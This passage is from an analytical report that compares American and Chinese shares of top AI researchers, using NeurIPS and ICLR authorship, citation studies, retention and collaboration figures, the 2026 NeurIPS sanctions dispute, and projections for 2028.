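Sampling papers also gives prolific authors more weight than sampling from a list of authors. Someone with four papers is about four times as likely as someone with one to appear in a random sample of papers, but is listed only once as an author. If prolific authors are unusually common in some countries, the two methods will give different country shares.

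The choice of method affects estimates of recent change. The Economist's method is closer to MacroPolo's, and by its figures the Chinese origin share rose by only 4 points between 2022 and 2025, which could be chance. By Carnegie's figures, it rose by 10 or 11 points. The rise in China's work share is more robust, at 9 to 14 points across the available figures.

### Two sets of figures for 2022

Carnegie reports that 46% of authors worked in the United States and 27% in China in 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang, also at the Carnegie Endowment, cite 42% and 28% from the same MacroPolo edition. The difference seems to come from whether companies are counted by headquarters or by physical location. MacroPolo used both rules in its first edition, counting by headquarters in a chart of authors at American institutions and by physical location in a chart of authors from China.

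Counting authors by their employer's headquarters instead of where they work would raise the American share and lower everyone else's, as happens here. The United States gains about 4 percentage points and China loses 1, so the other 3 must come from the rest of the world, most plausibly Europe. According to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, most leading European researchers outside universities work for American companies, for example at Google's DeepMind in London or Google's Zurich laboratory. Dropping authors with missing data would not produce this pattern, because it would tend to raise the Chinese share too.

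If this is right, 46% is the better figure to compare with the 59% for 2019, which also seems to be based on institution. With 42% instead, the American decline between 2022 and 2025 would be 8 points rather than 12, but China would still have overtaken the United States in those years.

### What happened to the researchers who were already in America

The American work share has fallen, but there was no mass return to China among the Chinese-origin authors who worked at American institutions in the 2019 sample. Sheehan and Zhuang traced all 100 of them and found that, in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Because the group is so small, the true share who moved to China could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

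Those who went back include two who founded companies, two who took senior posts at large technology firms and five who became professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.

Departures on this scale barely affect the conference totals. Chinese-origin authors at American institutions made up about 16% of authors at the 2019 conference, or about 800 people. If a tenth of them, about 80 people, moved to China and all had papers at NeurIPS 2025, they would be 0.3% of its 25,677 authors, while the share of authors working in the United States fell by 25 points. The conference has grown so much that at least four-fifths of the 2025 authors had no paper there in 2019. The shares changed mainly because most of these newcomers work outside the United States.

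The origins of authors at American institutions show which part of the American share shrank. In 2019, 31% of them had an American first degree and 27% had a Chinese one. KrASIA reports that the Chinese figure was 38% in 2022, and Carnegie finds that it rose another 4 points by 2025, which would make it 42%. In The Economist's sample, authors with Chinese and American first degrees each account for about 35%. Multiplying these percentages by the share of all authors who work at American institutions gives each group's share of the whole conference. For Carnegie, the American-origin figure comes from the retention rate.

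| Authors at US institutions, as a share of all NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2025, Carnegie | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| American origin | 18% | 12% | 11% |
| Chinese origin | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Any other origin | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| Total | 59% | 34% | 32% |

Chinese-origin authors account for only 2 to 5 points of the decline. Most of it comes from people of neither Chinese nor American origin, whose share fell from 25% to 10% or less. Their number still grew, from roughly 1,250 to at least 2,000, but the conference grew much faster. MacroPolo had already noted in its 2023 edition that authors were moving less. Among NeurIPS 2022 authors, 42% worked outside their country of origin, down 13 points from 2019, and a fifth of Indian-origin authors worked in India, up from almost none in 2019. South Korea retains 77% of its authors and Europe 60%, according to Carnegie's 2025 figures.

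New Chinese researchers also make different choices from those who settled in America before 2019. The Economist finds that fewer of them go abroad after their first degree, and more of those who leave eventually return. Among Chinese-origin authors with a foreign graduate degree, 12% worked in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. This is compatible with the small number of returns in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, because The Economist also counts people who studied outside the United States and recent graduates who went home for their first job. For example, its figure includes someone who started a doctorate at an American university in 2020 and left for Shenzhen in 2025, but that person could not have been among the 100 in the follow-up.

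## What do the shares say about who is ahead in AI?

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment call the contest between American and Chinese AI models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". They regard NeurIPS authors as the people most likely to advance the technology. The Economist reasons similarly from its own sample and concludes that the battle for talent is becoming one-sided, in China's favour. It quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks the United States could fall behind and says that for a country to lead, "winning developers is everything". Developers are a far larger group than conference authors, so Huang's remark supports counting people but not using NeurIPS authors as the sample.

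The argument rests on three premises:

1. Accepted papers identify the best researchers.
2. The best researchers drive progress in AI.
3. Researchers strengthen the country they work in, and not its rival.

China had the most accepted authors in 2025, so it should be ahead in AI if all three premises hold. But its work share was only about 1.2 times the American share, so a modest error in any premise could mean that China is not ahead.

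### Orals, awards and invited talks

NeurIPS authors have become less of an elite as their number grew fivefold between 2019 and 2025, which weakens Ma and Yang's comparison of them to the Navy SEALs.

Only 4% of papers at ICLR 2026, or roughly 214, were orals. According to AI World, Chinese institutions had about 40% of the affiliations on posters and 30% of those on orals, while American institutions had about 30% of those on posters and 40% of those on orals. An American affiliation was about 1.8 times as likely as a Chinese one to be on an oral. If the organisers had chosen the orals at random, China's share would usually have fallen within 7 points of 40%, so chance probably doesn't explain the shortfall. AI World reports a similar pattern at NeurIPS 2025.

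This is the best evidence in the conference data that the United States still leads in the strongest work. But reviewers and organisers choose orals before other researchers have had much time to use the results. Their choices also reflect what they find interesting, which may favour subjects popular in their own research community.

Awards are too rare to show who is ahead. Two of the three papers honoured at ICLR 2026 came from American institutions and the third from Europe, but a team at Alibaba had won a best-paper award at NeurIPS a few months earlier. Invited talks probably reflect reputations built over decades. Tie-Yan Liu, who is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December, spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research and now heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he will be the first person to give an invited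 talk at the main NeurIPS venue while working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute.

### Citations

Citations show whether other researchers used a paper. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* that China produced half as many of the world's 5% most-cited AI publications as the United States in 2010, and that the two were level by 2019. At 13 leading conferences in 2019, the United States still had 51% of papers and China 31%. So China did better on citations than on conference papers, but at ICLR 2026 it did worse on orals than on posters.

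One reason may be the size of China's research community, since a country with many researchers can produce many highly cited papers even if researchers elsewhere rarely cite them. Highly cited Chinese publications received 65% of their citations from within China, while American publications led in citations from abroad.

Foreign citations are not a neutral measure either. Zhao and colleagues examined which regions NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021 cited.

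| Citing papers | Citations to Chinese papers | Citations to American papers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 21% | 34% |
| American | 9% | 41% |

They compare these figures with their sample, which was 34% Chinese and 60% American, and conclude that each side under-cites the other. That baseline is too high, since only 21% of the citations even in Chinese papers were to Chinese work. As they note, cited papers tend to be older and so are less likely to be Chinese. Comparing the two rows is fairer. Chinese work's share of citations was 2.3 times as large in Chinese papers as in American ones, while American work's share was only 1.2 times as large in American papers as in Chinese ones. American authors seem to neglect Chinese work more than Chinese authors neglect American work.

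The separation is probably weaker than these figures suggest. Zhao and colleagues kept only 1,792 of 9,460 papers, after dropping those with missing author data, those from multinational companies and those with authors in more than one region. The two networks are most likely to meet in joint papers. Some of the neglect may also come from different interests. CSET found that China's most influential work was concentrated in computer vision and surveillance, and America's in deep-learning algorithms and AI ethics and safety.

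Total citations therefore favour the country with more researchers at home, while counting only foreign citations favours the country whose papers foreign researchers already read. CSET's finding of parity in 2019 is good evidence that Chinese research was influential, but weak evidence about which country was ahead.

### Researchers who don't publish

The Economist concedes that NeurIPS may not represent the field. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and China's preference for open models may encourage them to publish. Leading American researchers increasingly work at companies that keep their results secret.

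A small difference in publishing habits would be enough to explain China's lead. A country's number of authors at a conference depends on how many top researchers it has and how likely each is to appear there. Given The Economist's work shares of 37% for China and 32% for America, the two countries would have equal numbers of top researchers if those in America were 14% less likely to appear than those in China. With Carnegie's shares of 41% and 34%, the figure is 17%. Nobody seems to have measured the actual difference, but one of this size is plausible.

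But secrecy can't explain the whole trend. The ratio of Chinese to American authors rose about sixfold between 2019 and 2025. Changes in publishing habits could account for all of that only if American researchers' chances of appearing at these conferences had fallen sixfold relative to Chinese researchers' chances. It is therefore much more certain that China has gained on the United States than that it is now ahead.

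IJCAI, a broad AI conference outside the main four, is a partial test of the promotion incentive. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, grades conferences, and Chinese universities use the grades in promotions and performance reviews. The CCF recently lowered IJCAI from A to B. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that China still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and concludes that people overrate the grades' influence. But the article gives no figure for the previous year, and many authors had probably begun their papers before the downgrade.

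A country can have the most accepted papers without doing especially well in review. The same conference, IJCAI, accepted 541 Chinese papers, more than from any other country, but these were only 13.3% of Chinese submissions, a rate below the conference average. Austria's rate was 32.8%, though on far fewer submissions.

### The people who build the models

The Economist also looked at who builds leading models. Of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is well below the 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions who have a Chinese first degree, but the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and management staff. The two figures are compatible. If only the researchers on the list had Chinese degrees, a 35% share among them would mean that about 207 of the 483 people were researchers. At Meta, a leaked list suggested that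 half the researchers in its new "superintelligence lab" were from China.

None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. China can therefore train people to build a highly competitive model without sending them abroad, which supports the emphasis on talent. But the teams that build such models are small. GPT-5 had 483 contributors, less than 2% of the number of NeurIPS 2025 authors, so a country could have fewer authors overall and still have the best few teams.

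China had the most NeurIPS authors in 2025, but American laboratories still have the strongest models in late 2026. According to Ma and Yang, an American company releases a new leading model every few months, and a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, follows close behind.

Proponents of the talent argument can reply that talent takes time to affect models. China overtook the United States at NeurIPS only recently, and many of its authors are still students. But the American lead in models could also come from unpublished research, or from money and chips. The Economist notes that American engineers have plenty of capital and a regular supply of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Chinese models should overtake American ones as these students gain experience, if time is the explanation. But if the cause is chips, China could lead in authors for years and still trail in models.

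Published research also helps both countries. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that Western researchers invented the neural-network design behind today's models, while innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba changed other practices in the industry. Laboratories in each country can read the other's papers, so the argument is stronger when it is about researchers' skills, which a rival can't copy as easily.

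### Two countries, but not two separate teams

About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie estimated in a Nikkei Asia article, which KrASIA republished, that Chinese researchers contribute a quarter to a third of American AI research. Much of the talent that China educates therefore strengthens the United States.

Direct collaboration is less common. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 (2.7%) had authors from both US and Chinese institutions. WIRED considers this significant, but even if all 141 had first authors in China, they would make up less than 7% of the papers with first authors there.

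US-Chinese collaboration was probably more common in the past. About 200 NeurIPS papers in 2020 had both a Chinese institution and a foreign one. If half the foreign partners were American, US-Chinese papers made up about 5% of that conference. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. CSET found that joint work accounted for 24% of each country's highly cited AI publications that year.

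The decline in US-Chinese collaboration started from a high level. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, reports 64,325 joint US-Chinese AI publications from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as for the next pair, the United States and Britain. The two countries are increasingly rivals, but comparing their paper shares still misses much of the relationship because so many researchers in America were educated in China.

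### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook that barred organisations under US sanctions from submitting papers. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the handbook linked to a database covering companies under US export restrictions and others with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The rule would have excluded researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present at NeurIPS. US law limits business with these companies but doesn't bar publishing their research.

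The CCF responded on 25 March by urging Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organisers changed the rule, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential government-affiliated body, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and stop recognising that year's papers as representative work in applications to its own programmes. Huanqiu's text of the statement leaves room for China's specialist societies to assess the papers and give them credit, so CAST's measures were narrower than a national ban.

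NeurIPS withdrew the rule on 27 March. The NeurIPS web page *2026 Conference* blames a miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and its lawyers, who had linked to a broader set of restrictions than the conference had to follow. The revised rule covers only Specially Designated Nationals, a list that the US government uses mainly for terrorist and criminal groups. But Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) had named this same list as the basis of the original ban, which doesn't fit NeurIPS's explanation that the original restrictions were broader.

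The dispute continued after the reversal. In April The Wire China reported that CAST was keeping its position and had asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. At least six researchers had publicly refused to serve as area chairs, who oversee the review of a group of papers. One former area chair in China said many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared damaging their careers.

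No country count yet shows how many researchers stayed away, but a moderate boycott would change the ranking. In The Economist's first-author count for 2025, China would have lost its lead if authors had withheld 16% of the Chinese-led papers. A boycott wouldn't make Chinese researchers any less able, and their papers might raise China's share at another conference instead.

American visa policy can move the shares in the other direction. A student who can't get a visa for a doctorate at Stanford may write much the same paper in Beijing, where it counts for China. Carnegie attributes China's higher retention rate to better jobs at home and tighter American visa rules, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. If retention had stayed at its 2022 level of 57%, China's work share in 2025 would have been about 34%. The United States would have had about the same share if none of the additional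 people leaving China had gone there, and about 41% if all of them had.

The researchers' ability would be the same in each case. But unlike a boycott, which changes only where people publish, these moves affect national strength, because a researcher who stays in China can train students and join companies there.

Visas for attending a conference affect the shares less. At IJCAI 2026 in Bremen, Germany, China had the most registrations, but German officials in Guangzhou refused many visas and few Chinese researchers came. The conference had already accepted their papers. Repeated refusals could still discourage people from submitting.

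### How well do the forecasts hold up?

One of the best-known projections comes from *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, which Cady and Etzioni wrote for the Allen Institute for AI in 2019. They fitted straight lines to five years of data and predicted that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1% in 2025.

The projection implied that China would draw level in the top 5% between 2020 and 2025. CSET found parity in 2019, which suggests that this first prediction was about right or slightly too late. The comparison is rough because CSET's data also include preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. The series ends in 2019, so it can't be used to test the prediction for the top 1%.

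China overtook the United States at NeurIPS at about the time Cady and Etzioni predicted for the top 1% of AI papers, but this doesn't confirm their forecast. They ranked all AI papers by citations, not by conference acceptance, and there were more than 143,000 AI papers in 2018 alone.

At CSET's 13 selective conferences, the American lead over China shrank from 42 percentage points in 2010 to 20 in 2019. If the lead had kept shrinking at that pace, China would have caught up in about 2027, two or three years later than it did at NeurIPS.

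The Economist suggests that, if the trend of the past decade continues, top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one in 2028. In the tracker's work shares for 2019 and 2022, combined with either The Economist's or Carnegie's shares for 2025, China gained 13 to 15 percentage points every three years and the United States lost 12.5 to 13.5. Another three years at that pace would give China 50% to 56% and the United States 18.5% to 21.5%, a ratio of 2.6 or 2.7 to one. But at the same pace the American share would reach zero by about 2033, which is hard to believe.

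The logarithm of the ratio avoids this problem. Let

L = ln(China's work share / US work share).

L is 0 when the countries are level and 0.69 when China leads by two to one. However far L rises, neither share reaches zero. L rose by 1.15 between 2019 and 2022, but by only 0.68 to 0.72 between 2022 and 2025. In other words, the ratio first tripled and then doubled. If each increase is smaller than the last by the same proportion, then

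L(2028) = L(2025) + d₂² / d₁,

where d₁ is the first increase and d₂ the second.

| Chinese researchers per American one in 2028 | The Economist's 2025 shares | Carnegie's 2025 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Log-ratio, same increase as in 2022–2025 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Log-ratio, slowing | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Log-ratio, slowing, with 42% and 28% for 2022 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last row uses the alternative 2022 shares for the United States and China that Sheehan and Zhuang cite. With these shares, the recent slowdown is sharper, and on The Economist's figures the ratio would never reach two to one, whereas with the usual 2022 shares it would do so by about 2030.

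A two-to-one ratio in 2028 is therefore possible, but only if China's relative growth slows less than it did between 2022 and 2025. A ratio between 1.5 and 2 looks more likely. Three data points are too few to tell whether the slowdown will continue, and a lasting Chinese boycott of NeurIPS would make the conference a poor place to check.
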